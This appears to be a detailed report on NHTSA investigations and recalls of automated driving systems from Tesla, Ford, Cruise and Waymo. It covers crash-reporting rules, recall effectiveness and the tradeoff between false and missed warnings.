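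A "voluntary" recall need not be an admission. In the chronology of its recall report, Tesla wrote that it was acting to resolve the investigation "while not concurring with the agency's analysis". It also emphasized that the driver is the operator of the car and must keep both hands on the wheel and intervene when necessary. But when NHTSA closed EA22-002 on April 25, 2024, it wrote that its analysis "aligns with Tesla's conclusion" in the recall report. Someone who reads only the closing document could easily think the two sides had agreed.

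Tesla sent the remedy as an over-the-air update. The letter that NHTSA sent Tesla in May 2024 lists five changes:

- Owners could choose to start Autopilot with a single pull of the control stalk. With this option on, steering too hard cancels cruise control along with Autosteer, so the car slows noticeably and the driver is more likely to realize that it has stopped steering.
- Away from highways, the car checks attention more strictly as it approaches traffic lights and other traffic controls.
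- It monitors the driver more closely just after Autopilot starts.
- A driver whom the system has forced out of Autopilot three or five times, depending on whether the car has a usable cabin camera, loses access to it for a week.
- On the Model 3 and Model Y, the attention message is larger and higher on the screen.

These changes all try to keep the driver involved, and none helps the car detect a stationary vehicle. The stricter checks at traffic controls would not have applied to the 16 emergency-scene and road-work crashes, which all happened on highways.

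### Whether the recall worked

On the day it closed EA22-002, NHTSA opened recall query RQ24-009 to examine whether the remedy was adequate. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 known crashes in updated cars, none with a recorded injury. In nine the car hit something in its path, in six it lost grip, and in five the driver had unintentionally switched off Autosteer.

Twenty crashes in about four and a half months is roughly 4 a month, compared with about 18 a month (216 crashes of the same three types) in the last year of the earlier review. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because the 20 come from a preliminary count and include only cars that had already received the update, which Tesla rolled out in stages. Without the miles driven with the new software, nobody can tell how much of the drop was real. NHTSA asked Tesla for mileage with and without Autopilot,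 by month before the recall and by week after it, with updated cars listed separately.

NHTSA had other doubts about the remedy. The single-pull option was off by default in cars already on the road when they received the update, and drivers could switch it on or off, even while driving. Tesla had also changed the sensitivity of the extra monitoring after Autopilot starts. NHTSA asked why Tesla had released updates to reduce hydroplaning crashes and collisions in high-speed turn lanes without including them in the recall.

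With the cabin camera blocked, the agency's test center found no difference in when warnings began before and after the update. Fortune (2024) reported this more broadly, as no difference in warnings before and after the recall. The narrower finding is still a problem because a driver who wants to look away can cover the camera. Phil Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon professor who studies automated driving safety, told the press that Tesla had tried to do as little as possible.

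NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that 2,007,492 cars, or 98.8% of those recalled, now have the update. That rate would be hard to reach if owners had to take their cars to a workshop. It measures only installation, so a car whose owner never switched on the single-pull option still counts as repaired.

NHTSA does not appear to have published a document closing the inquiry as of early December 2026, more than two and a half years after opening it.

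### BlueCruise and the 62 mph limit

Ford's BlueCruise lacks several of the features that NHTSA criticized in Autopilot. It allows hands-free driving only on certain roads, which the car identifies by GPS, and a camera checks whether drivers are watching the road. Two Mustang Mach-Es using BlueCruise still hit stationary vehicles within nine days of each other.

The first crash happened in San Antonio, Texas, on February 24, 2024. A Honda CR-V had stopped in the middle of three lanes on Interstate 10 at around 9:50 p.m., and a Ford Mustang Mach-E ran into the back of it, Newsday reported. One person died. Another driver had changed lanes in time to avoid the Honda, then saw the collision in her mirror, according to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot order recalls. On March 3, two people died in a crash in Philadelphia.

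Ford reported both crashes under the Standing General Order, and NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24-012, on April 25, two months after the San Antonio crash. With Tesla, more than three years passed between the first listed crash and the investigation, and the order did not exist for nearly all of that time. NHTSA may also have moved faster on Ford partly because it had learned by then what to look for. It upgraded the Ford case to an engineering analysis, EA25-001, in January 2025. The summary table in NHTSA's *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2025), which covers an estimated 129,222 cars, lists no owner complaints among its four BlueCruise crashes.

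Both Mach-Es were going over 70 mph at night. Neither driver braked or steered away, and neither BlueCruise nor Ford's separate collision-avoidance system slowed the car. Speed alone could explain why BlueCruise did not slow down. Ford designed its cruise control not to respond to stationary objects when the car approaches them at 62 mph (100 km/h) or more, because the sensors may falsely detect stationary objects at long distances.

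The 62 mph limit illustrates the tradeoff between missed obstacles and phantom braking. If the cruise control responds to every distant detection, the car will sometimes brake hard when nothing is there, as Tesla owners complained, but if it ignores those detections, the driver has to notice a stalled car. Better sensors can reduce both errors, but with the same sensors, reducing one usually increases the other. Ford's cruise control was working as designed in these crashes, so the safety question is whether drivers knew about the limit and could respond in time.

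Across BlueCruise and Ford's simpler hands-on system, NHTSA identified 32 crashes and 2,004 reports without a crash. In the reports without a crash, it saw a trend of drivers complaining that cruise control had not reacted to a stopped or slow vehicle. The drivers often had not expected this and had to brake hard or depend on the collision-avoidance system. Not all 2,004 reports describe the same problem, and they come from a group of about 2.5 million Fords and Lincolns. Even so, near misses can reveal a weakness that a few crashes would leave uncertain.

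At a meeting on March 31, 2026, the NTSB concluded that drivers' overreliance on the automation had contributed to both crashes (*Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode*, 2026). It blamed the Philadelphia crash on the driver's impairment from alcohol, possibly worsened by cannabis, and on distraction, probably by a phone. It also faulted Ford for poorly integrating its speed management with BlueCruise, which allowed the car to travel about 27 mph over the limit in a work zone. The driver is charged with homicide while driving under the influence.

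Ford says BlueCruise is not fully autonomous and monitors drivers to make sure they pay attention, according to Newsday. The Philadelphia crash suggests that this monitoring is not enough, although a drunk driver is a hard test for any system. The NTSB called for driver monitoring that detects distraction better, and for rules requiring cars to record crash data and automatically notify someone of a crash. Depending on how regulators write it, a notification rule could also narrow the gaps in Tesla's remote data.

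NHTSA sent Ford more questions in June 2025 (*Information Request ID EA25001-01*, 2025). Ford answered on August 6 and later amended some of its answers. The case appears to still be open and does not seem to have led to a recall. NHTSA's 18-month goal for completing an engineering analysis passed in July 2026.

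## Full Self-Driving in poor visibility and the crash-reporting order

Owners complained to NHTSA about only 12 of the 467 Autopilot crashes that the agency treated as relevant to its main investigation. NHTSA learned of many of the others from companies' reports under the 2021 Standing General Order. Before the order, according to NHTSA (2022), the agency depended on sources such as news stories, owners' complaints and whatever companies volunteered, and the information varied between manufacturers. In October 2024, four reports under the order led NHTSA to investigate how Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) performs in glare, fog and dust.

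### Who must report, and when

The order applies only to companies that NHTSA names in it. There are 106 of them, according to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), including carmakers, suppliers and robotaxi operators. Owners, independent dealers and police officers have no duty to report.

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) covers a crash on a public road if the automation was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended. A driver's attempt to switch the system on also counts, even if the car rejected it. A car at 70 mph travels about 940 metres in 30 seconds, so the order includes crashes in which the driver had taken over well before the impact. NHTSA keeps the window this long to allow for the handover between car and driver, and for drivers who are unsure whether the system is still on.

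Whether the company must then file a report depends on how bad the crash was and how much of the driving the system does.

| Result of the crash | Level 2 | Levels 3 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Death, or anyone taken to hospital | Within 5 days | Within 5 days |
| Pedestrian, cyclist, motorcyclist or similar road user hit | Within 5 days | Within 5 days |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | Within 5 days | Within 5 days |
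| Vehicle towed away, none of the above | No report | Within 5 days |
| Only property damage, likely over $1,000 | No report | Monthly |
| Less damage, but the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle | No report | Monthly |

The reporting deadline runs from the day the company has notice of the crash. Notice can come from almost any source, including the car's own data, a news story, a customer's letter or a lawsuit, and an unverified allegation is enough.

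Suppose the imaginary car with the cracked sensor had hit the parked van on Monday, March 2, 2026, and its airbag had opened. If the car sent crash data to the manufacturer that day, the report was due on Saturday, March 7, because the five-day deadline is not extended for weekends. If the car sent no data and the manufacturer first heard of the crash from the owner's lawyer on June 1, a report on June 6 would also be on time.

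If the company later receives important new information, such as news that an injured person has died, it must update the report by the 15th of the following month, but it has no duty to seek that information. A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully risks a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, up to a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

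### The 2025 amendment and the 2026 renewal

In late 2024 Reuters reported that one of President-elect Trump's transition teams had recommended abolishing the order. NHTSA kept it but issued a less demanding version on April 24, 2025, which took effect on June 16. The new version dropped a one-day deadline for some reports, let one company report a crash on behalf of several, and no longer required monthly reports from companies with nothing to report.

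The change in the fourth row of the table matters most for privately owned cars. Companies used to have to report Level 2 crashes in which a vehicle was towed away, but now they must do so only if the crash also meets another criterion. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* (2025) criticized this change and said that the amendment did nothing about companies that under-report. Most crashes don't set off an airbag, so a car can easily be undrivable without one opening. Comparisons of Level 2 totals from before and after June 2025 have to allow for the missing tow-away crashes.

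The order runs until April 2028, but a federal agency also needs approval from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to collect information from the public. OMB last approved this collection on March 6, 2023, for three years. NHTSA published its renewal request on March 4, 2026, two days before that approval was due to expire, and a second notice in May. It asked for a "reinstatement", which suggests the old approval had lapsed by then. This could matter in a dispute, because the law does not require anyone to answer a federal information request that lacks valid approval. It is unclear whether OMB has granted the renewal, but at least Tesla was still filing reports on crashes in July 2026.

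### The totals and NHTSA's warnings about them

NHTSA received reports of 392 Level 2 crashes in the order's first eleven months, through May 15, 2022. It now expects about 3,704 Level 2 reports a year from 43 companies, which it says is consistent with what it has been receiving. In a NHTSA presentation, Espeland (2026) counted 1,493 separate crashes involving highly automated vehicles, mostly robotaxis, from July 2021 to June 2025.

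Tesla files most of the Level 2 reports. Electrek (2026), an electric vehicle news site, combined NHTSA's latest data with its archive, removed duplicates and found 207 Tesla crashes in May 2026, a record at the time. *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026), an article on the same site, reports 135 crashes in March, 209 in June and 236 in July. Four of the July crashes were fatal, killing seven people. At the July pace, Tesla would report about 2,800 crashes a year, around three quarters of the number NHTSA expects from all 43 companies.

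Tesla's count of reported crashes rose by 75% between March and July. Its driver assistance may have gotten worse, owners may have used it for more miles, or Tesla may have gotten better at finding crashes in its own data. The order does not require companies to report mileage. If owners drove 75% more miles with the system on, the rate of reported crashes did not change.

NHTSA's data page, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, warns against using these counts to compare companies. A company that gets good data remotely from its cars will report more crashes than one that relies on customer reports, even if their cars are equally safe, and customers may not mention that the system was on. NHTSA also notes that first reports are often incomplete, that some crashes appear more than once, and that companies have sometimes confused Level 2 with higher levels. It cautions against assuming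 that the data are representative of all crashes.

The same caution applies to deaths. The Verge Today's *Tesla autopilot fsd crash report delay nhtsa*, a copy of a Verge story, says Tesla accounted for 40 of the 43 fatal crashes reported under the order at the time. Fatal crashes are harder to overlook than minor ones, so Tesla's better data probably explains less of its lead here, but a manufacturer can still learn of a death without learning that its system was on. A letter from Senator Markey's office says some of the worst crashes may be missing from Tesla's own data because they can disable the car's transmitter.

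### Four crashes in glare, fog and dust

On October 17, 2024, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24-031, of an estimated 2.41 million Teslas with FSD. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four reports filed under the crash-reporting order. In each, a Tesla using FSD drove into an area of poor visibility and crashed. One crash killed a pedestrian, and another injured someone.

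Four reports of crashes in similar circumstances were enough for NHTSA's defect investigators to open this investigation. Neither a total nor a rate could have prompted it, because four crashes are a tiny share of the thousands in the data and NHTSA had no figure for the miles that people drive with FSD in fog.

NHTSA had identified nine crashes when it closed the evaluation on March 18, 2026, after 17 months rather than the targeted eight. Two came from Tesla and seven from reports under the order or the news media. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) still gives one death and one injury. The columns for owner complaints and early-warning reports all show zero. NHTSA's *Closing Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2026), which would list any complaints behind the case, has no entries.

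Apart from any fear of blame, these drivers may not have known there was anything to complain about. The alleged defect is a failure to warn the driver, and someone who hits a car in blinding sun will probably blame the sun and not wonder why no alert appeared on the screen.

The count of nine is probably too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its internal data and labelling prevented it from uniformly identifying crashes in which FSD was on, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting over parts of the period. This problem is separate from the gaps in Tesla's remote data, which concern crashes that never reach the company. With poor labels, Tesla could have had the record of a crash on its servers and still missed it in a search for FSD crashes. The order defines notice to include information from any internal source, so Tesla arguably had notice of such crashes and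 should have reported them.

NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26-002, on the day it closed the preliminary evaluation. The new case covers an estimated 3,203,754 cars, a third more than before, mainly because it includes the 2025 and 2026 models. According to the opening document, also titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2026), the agency is examining six more recent incidents that may be related. If all six are, the number of incidents would rise to 15.

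### How the warning failed

FSD uses only cameras to see the road. When Tesla began removing radar in mid-2021, it also developed what NHTSA calls a degradation detection system and sent it to cars as a software update. This software is supposed to recognize when the cameras can no longer see well enough and warn the driver in time to take over. Ordinary rain and darkness are less of a problem because the car has wipers and headlights. The car has nothing similar for fog or airborne dust, and adjusting a camera's exposure only sometimes helps with a low sun.

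In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the software did not recognize these common conditions or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes of this kind, and in each of them FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The two failures can easily happen together if the software checks the cameras using their own images, because a washed-out picture in which a car has disappeared may look much like a picture of an empty road.

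A last-moment alert is of little use because a car at 70 mph takes about six seconds to stop, including the driver's reaction time. But glare and fog also blind people. For its Autopilot investigation, NHTSA published how long each hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver. It has released no such figures for the nine FSD crashes, so it is hard to tell how many of them a timely warning would have prevented.

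Tesla began developing an update to the software on June 28, 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it. NHTSA is also concerned about the updated version. When it opened the engineering analysis, it still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

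Tesla cannot simply make the software warn drivers more readily, because it would also give more false warnings. In an invented example, the cameras are impaired for 100 of 100,000 minutes of driving.

| | Sensitive setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Impaired minutes with a warning | 90 | 60 |
| Impaired minutes missed | 10 | 40 |
| Clear minutes with a false warning | 999 (1%) | 100 (0.1%) |
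| Share of warnings that are real | 8% | 38% |

Eleven of every twelve warnings are false with the sensitive setting, and drivers will soon learn to ignore them. The strict setting gives drivers more reason to heed the warnings, but the software misses four times as many dangerous minutes.

NHTSA asked Tesla about this tradeoff in a letter sent on July 2, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). The agency requested the number of correct and false detections, the thresholds, and the dates of and reasons for any adjustments. It also asked what Tesla has done since April 2023 to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes made FSD miss more real hazards. Owners had complained loudly about phantom braking but not at all about missing warnings, so a company that responded only to complaints would have had a reason to make its software less sensitive.

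In 2024, Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. Tesla may have wanted to stop annoying drivers with an alert that was often false, but its reasons are not public. Drivers who have stopped paying attention need the alert most, and a silent yellow message is easier for them to miss than a red one with a chime.

### "Radar Saves Us"

The fourth of the 24 requests in NHTSA's July letter concerns an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", which Tesla had handed over during the preliminary evaluation. NHTSA writes that the document appears particularly relevant to changes in the detection software and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of driving by cameras alone. The agency asks for the related emails, meeting notes, test records and safety assessments.

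The document is not public. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* says it almost certainly contains Tesla's own analysis showing that radar catches things that cameras miss, but this is a guess from the title. The document could equally be one engineer's argument for keeping radar, or an account of a few cases in which radar happened to help. However, NHTSA has read it and asked for all the related material, which suggests that it contains something substantial.

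In private messages to Fred Lambert, Electrek's editor, Tesla chief executive Elon Musk defended relying on cameras alone. He conceded that cameras combined with high-resolution radar would be better, but said no such radar existed at the time. He argued that cameras had become so good that ordinary radar added more noise than information and made the car less safe. Lambert replied that high-resolution radars were already available, and Musk did not respond to that point. Electrek also reports that Tesla engineers had tried to talk Musk out of removing radar.

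Musk's argument has some merit, because an extra sensor can make a car worse if the software relies on a bad signal too often. Ordinary radar is poor at telling a stopped car from a bridge or a sign, and when radar and camera disagree, the software has to choose which signal to use. Ford set its 62 mph limit because of similar false detections.

But the argument concerns safety on average, and most driving takes place in good visibility. Radio waves pass through fog and dust, and sun glare does not blind radar. Even if ordinary radar caused problems on clear days, a car could in principle have ignored it then and relied on it when the cameras failed. That would require the car to detect when its cameras were failing, which the software in this investigation did not do.

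On an earnings call in April 2025, Tesla said it had developed "direct photon counting", a way of processing camera signals that it said eliminates the problem with glare. NHTSA asks which cars and software versions have this feature, how Tesla tested it, and whether it would have helped in each crash. Glare is only one of the three conditions, and processing cannot recover light that fog or dust has blocked.

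The letter also quotes 15 public statements by Tesla and Musk and asks whether each is accurate. In one, Tesla wrote that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". In another, Musk wrote that it "can operate in all conditions", in reply to a post saying that FSD struggles in fog, rain and direct sunlight. These statements are relevant to the defect because drivers who believe them have less reason to take over in fog.

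Tesla had until August 12, 2026 to answer, unless NHTSA granted an extension. The investigation still appears to be open as of early December, with no recall or public decision. NHTSA aims to finish an engineering analysis within 18 months, which would be by September 2027.

### What Tesla redacts

A company can ask NHTSA to keep three parts of a crash report confidential: the version of the automation software, whether the car was within the system's operational design domain (the conditions it is designed for), and the narrative, a free-text account of the crash. NHTSA withholds these parts until its chief counsel rules on the request. Tesla redacted all three in each of the four fatal-crash reports for July 2026, according to Lambert.

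NHTSA can read the full reports, so redaction did not stop it from noticing the four crashes in glare, fog and dust. Outsiders could hardly have noticed them, because a company would most naturally mention such conditions in the narrative, which is redacted. The software version is also redacted, so outsiders cannot check whether crashes became rarer after an update.

Lambert tried to fill in the missing parts of the July reports by matching the remaining details with police statements and news stories. One report seems to concern a July 12 crash in Upper Marlboro, Maryland. A Model 3 working as a rideshare car turned left across the path of a motorcycle, and two people on the motorcycle and one in the Tesla died. Police said the Tesla failed to yield. Tesla's report lists driver assistance as "Verified Engaged" and records a left turn at 20 mph.

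This work is useful, but it can't establish what caused the crash, because "engaged" means only that the system was on at some point in the 30 seconds before the crash. The car may have made the turn by itself, or the driver may have taken over and misjudged the gap. The narrative might show which happened, but readers of the public data cannot see it.

### Late and incomplete reports

The pedestrian in the FSD case died on November 28, 2023, and NHTSA dates Tesla's report to June 27, 2024, seven months later. The delay was not necessarily a violation, because the deadline depends on when Tesla had notice, and NHTSA's summary does not give that date. But the agency went seven months without the report, while other drivers continued to use FSD in glare without the update that Tesla began developing the day after it reported the crash.

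In August 2025, NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla's crash reporting because many reports had arrived months after the crashes. Tesla blamed a data collection problem that it said it had fixed, according to The Verge.

The clearest case of enforcement concerns Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors. On October 2, 2023, in San Francisco, a driver hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her too, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) while trying to pull over. Cruise reported the crash to NHTSA under the order but left out the dragging.

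The missing detail, that the car drove on with the woman underneath it, was the best evidence of a software fault. Any car might have hit a person thrown in front of it, but an attentive driver would not have driven on. In November 2023, Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they behave after a crash.

In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a civil penalty of $1.5 million, about 1% of today's maximum, and to accept closer supervision of its reporting. In November 2024 it admitted to the Justice Department that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to a criminal fine of $500,000. The case also shows that a database can look complete and still be misleading. Cruise had filed a report on this crash, so a count of crashes would have included it without showing that anything was wrong with the report.

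### The dispute over the order's scope

Most of the fourteen comments on NHTSA's renewal request favoured keeping the order. The main opponent was the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers. It wants to end all Level 2 reporting, arguing that the driver remains in control. It says that about half of new cars in the 2025 model year offered hands-on Level 2 steering with adaptive cruise control, and that a requirement this broad should be set by a regulation with full public consultation. It also says that NHTSA underestimates the work, because companies must check every crash they hear about, even those they don't have to report.

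The last point is fair, though the hours involved are small. NHTSA expects companies to spend 7,396 hours a year writing Level 2 reports. The alliance says manufacturers submitted about 18,000 injury, death and property damage claims and notices a year under the early-warning rules from 2018 to 2022. If checking each one took half an hour, that would add 9,000 hours and more than double NHTSA's estimate. The total would still be the work of about eight full-time employees across the whole industry.

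The alliance's stronger claim is that NHTSA would lose little without Level 2 reports, because it would still have the early-warning data and owners' complaints. The FSD case tests that claim directly, and none of the nine crashes came from those two sources. Complaints worked much better for phantom braking. NHTSA kept the Level 2 requirement, saying the reports had informed many investigations.

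The alliance would also shorten the reporting window from 30 seconds to five, as in an international rule on driver assistance. Many crashes would still be reported, because Autopilot often switched off less than a second before impact. But NHTSA studied 55 crashes in which the driver had unintentionally switched off Autosteer, and 12 of them happened five seconds or more afterwards. The longer window is meant to catch crashes like these, in which the driver is confused about who is steering.

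The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, wants to keep the order and improve the data. IIHS (2026) tried to use the reports to compare Level 4 vehicles with human drivers. It discarded 25% of the separate records because the incident was not on a public road, a person was driving or there had been no crash. Of the rest, 78% were less serious than anything people typically report to the police. This left about 17 of every 100 records for the comparison. IIHS asks for monthly mileage by location, a single up-to-date record for each crash, and an end to the redaction of whole narratives.

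NHTSA declined to add mileage to the order, which it describes as an early-warning mechanism never meant to support "apples-to-apples" comparisons. It says it can request mileage when it investigates, and in the July letter it asked Tesla for monthly miles driven with FSD, with Autopilot and manually since July 2024. This is reasonable for finding defects, since four similar crashes were enough to open the FSD case. But without mileage, no one outside the agency can tell whether driver assistance is getting safer, and even NHTSA's request doesn't separate miles driven in fog from those driven in clear weather.

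Consumer Reports also supports the renewal but objects to the redactions and to making the duty to report depend on whether a company has notice of a crash. Its *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* cites the two fatal BlueCruise crashes of 2024. Ford collected data from its cars to evaluate the system, but had not designed that collection to send crash data. It learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from a social media post, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, when NTSB investigators called. Consumer Reports proposes that a company technically able to monitor its cars should have a duty to find and report their crashes.

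NHTSA replied that notice of a crash already covers information from any source. That does not answer the objection, because Ford had no information until somebody posted about the crash. Under the current rule, a carmaker that collects less data has fewer crashes to report and looks safer in the totals. NHTSA also refused to require reports of near misses, citing the burden on companies, although 2,004 reports without a crash had helped it identify the pattern in Ford's systems.

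The agency plans to make the order a permanent regulation and says it will reconsider the 30-second window when it does. Its proposal would reopen the argument over Level 2, this time with the formal consultation that the carmakers have asked for.

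## Traffic violations and parking collisions: fixes with and without a recall

Owners complained to NHTSA about FSD's traffic violations, which drivers notice, but not about the nine FSD crashes in glare, fog and dust. When the agency began investigating the violations in October 2025, 44 of its 58 reports were owners' complaints. Tesla had already recalled FSD twice for breaking traffic rules, in 2022 and 2023, and the remedy both times was an over-the-air update.

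### Rolling stops by design

The 2022 recall, 22V-037, covered about 54,000 cars with the test version of FSD. Tesla had programmed these cars to roll through all-way stops at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h) if the speed limit on every road at the intersection was 30 mph or less and the car detected no moving vehicles, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. The description of the "Assertive" driving profile, one of several that owners could choose, mentioned rolling stops. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries from the feature and switched it off after meeting with NHTSA.

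These cars broke the law because Tesla's engineers had designed them to copy a habit of human drivers, not because anything malfunctioned. Ford's 62 mph limit on responding to stationary objects was also deliberate, but Ford chose it to work around a weakness in its sensors.

Complaints are a poor way to find a fault of this kind. An owner who had picked the "Assertive" profile got the behavior described in the menu, and other drivers at the intersection could not tell whether a person or software was rolling through without stopping. But anyone who read the menu could find the feature before it caused an incident.

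Tesla's choice had some basis, since many people roll through empty intersections and a car at 5.6 mph needs only about half a metre to stop once it brakes hard. But the feature was safe only if the car had detected everyone nearby, and a full stop gives some protection to people the car has missed. Tesla had also made the decision in advance for every car using that setting, whereas a driver who rolls through a stop sign decides for one car at one intersection.

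### The 2023 recall and the violations that followed

In February 2023 Tesla recalled about 363,000 cars with FSD (23V-085). According to NHTSA, these cars could go straight from a turn-only lane, enter an intersection on a steady yellow light without due caution, or respond too little to a change in the speed limit. They could also go through a stop sign without a complete stop, a year after the recall for rolling stops. Tesla disagreed with NHTSA's analysis but issued the recall anyway, as it did with Autopilot ten months later. Tesla knew of 18 warranty claims that might be related and knew of no injuries.

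NHTSA opened its next case, PE25-012, on October 7, 2025. It covers every Tesla that has had FSD, an estimated 2,882,566 cars. The 58 reports in NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) include 14 crashes and 23 injuries but no deaths. This table compares the behaviours in the two recalls with the main ones in the new case.

| Behaviour | 2022 recall | 2023 recall | Reports at the opening of PE25-012 |
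|---|---|---|---|
| Not stopping fully at a stop sign | Yes | Yes | Not a main type |
| Entering on a steady yellow light | No | Yes | Not a main type |
| Responding too little to a new speed limit | No | Yes | Not a main type |
| Using the wrong lane at an intersection, such as going straight from a turn-only lane | No | Yes | 11 |
| Failing to obey a red light | No | No | 25 |
| Entering an opposing lane or a road in the wrong direction | No | No | 22 |

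Some complaints describe more than one violation, so the counts in the last column can't be added up.

Owners were still reporting lane errors more than two years after the 2023 recall, so the recall did not eliminate them. Neither recall covered red lights or opposing lanes. Reports of those violations therefore show that the car could still break other rules after Tesla repaired the named behaviours, but not that a remedy failed. Tesla had also replaced much of FSD's hand-written driving code with neural networks trained on video of people driving, so the software NHTSA is now investigating is largely different from the software Tesla repaired in 2023. Such a network could learn to roll through stop signs from those videos without any engineer choosing that behaviour, and Tesla could not then remove it by deleting a rule.

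It is unclear whether violations have become more frequent. The new case covers 2.9 million cars, eight times as many as the 2023 recall, so reports could increase even if the rate per mile fell. Many of those cars may have had FSD only for a free trial. In a 2025 letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID PE25012-01*, NHTSA asked for monthly miles with FSD on and off and asked how each car got FSD, but it has not published a rate.

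### Red lights in Joppa

In six of the crashes reported under the Standing General Order, a Tesla using FSD drove into an intersection against a red light and collided with other vehicles. Four of the six caused injuries. In at least some of them, the car had first come to a complete stop.

A driver whose car has just stopped correctly at a red light has little reason to keep a foot over the brake. If the car then accelerates at a moderate 2 metres per second squared, it travels 4 metres in two seconds and 9 metres in three, far enough at many intersections to reach crossing traffic. NHTSA is therefore focusing on whether FSD's unexpected manoeuvres leave drivers enough time to supervise. It asked Tesla for a timeline of every crash, starting 30 seconds before the first violation, and for an assessment of whether an attentive driver could have intervened.

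Several incidents happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland, which suggested to NHTSA that the problem might be repeatable. This is stronger evidence than the agency had for the complaints of sudden acceleration in Teslas, because investigators can go to an intersection and watch what the car does there. Tesla has since acted to fix the problem in Joppa, but NHTSA does not describe what the company did. A correction for one intersection might do nothing for others with a similar layout.

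Although owners supplied three quarters of the reports, they reported only 3 of the 14 crashes. NHTSA learned of the other 11 through the Standing General Order. Owners mostly complained about near misses, even when drivers could easily blame the car.

By December 3, 2025, NHTSA had 62 complaints, 14 reports filed under its crash-reporting order and 4 media reports. The 18 additional complaints in eight weeks may only reflect publicity about the investigation, as with the phantom braking complaints.

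### Where the Tesla case stands

Tesla's answers were due on January 19, 2026, but NHTSA extended the deadline for at least some of them to February 23. Tesla (2026) said it was answering three large requests at once and that part of the response period fell over the holidays. It also said that searching its files for words that might describe a traffic violation returned many unrelated items. Tesla may therefore hold many relevant complaints that it cannot easily count, much as it could not reliably identify crashes that happened with FSD on.

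NHTSA and Tesla had met several times about the violations by April 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026). The agency's eight-month goal passed in June, and as of early December the case seems to be open, with no recall. Tesla released an FSD update the week the investigation became public (Carrier Management, 2025), but it is not clear whether the update addressed these violations.

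Crashes at stop signs have also continued. Lambert (2026), in *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man*, reports that a Model 3 ran a stop sign in Buena Vista, New Jersey, and killed an 82-year-old man, and that Tesla's data confirm driver assistance was on. It is unclear whether the system was FSD, which is supposed to stop at stop signs, or basic Autopilot, which is not designed to. FSD may have failed, or the driver may have expected too much of Autopilot.

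### Waymo's taxis and school buses

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, runs Level 4 cars with no driver to blame for a violation. Texas drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and has extended its stop arm, and must wait until the bus has finished its stop. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars sometimes stopped for these buses but drove on too early.

NHTSA opened investigation PE25-013 on October 17, 2025, after a media report of one incident, according to its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). The best count came from Austin, where school bus cameras film vehicles that pass illegally. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), the school district's November 20 letter to Waymo, lists 19 violations since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week. In one, a Waymo car drove past a bus moments after a student had crossed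 in front of the car, while the student was still in the road.

The district demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Waymo refused to suspend service, saying its software fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the fault to a software release dated August 20, 2025, that changed how the cars predicted what others would do. The cars already had a feature that kept them from getting in the way of priority vehicles such as buses, and it had worked without this problem before the release. Afterward, the software could classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus and move the car on to clear the way. Tesla chose its rolling stop deliberately, but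 this behavior was an unintended result of combining a feature and a prediction method that each had a sensible purpose.

Waymo dates the first known event to September 22, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then drove on. Its engineers identified the cause in October, and the company updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between November 5 and November 17. Its safety board decided on a recall on December 2, and the company filed the report on December 10. Waymo knew of 12 police citations and no collisions.

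The chronology in that report omits NHTSA's investigation, the school district, and a November 24 email from the head of NHTSA's defects office. In that email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025) asked Waymo whether it had a software fix and whether it planned to file a recall for it. Waymo decided on the recall eight days later. Someone who read only the recall report would probably think the company had found the fault, repaired it and declared a recall without outside pressure.

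### What the Waymo recall changed

The recall changed nothing on the cars, because all of them already had the update. Waymo owns the whole fleet, so it did not have to send letters to owners. The recall did add a public explanation of the fault and a formal remedy that NHTSA could later check.

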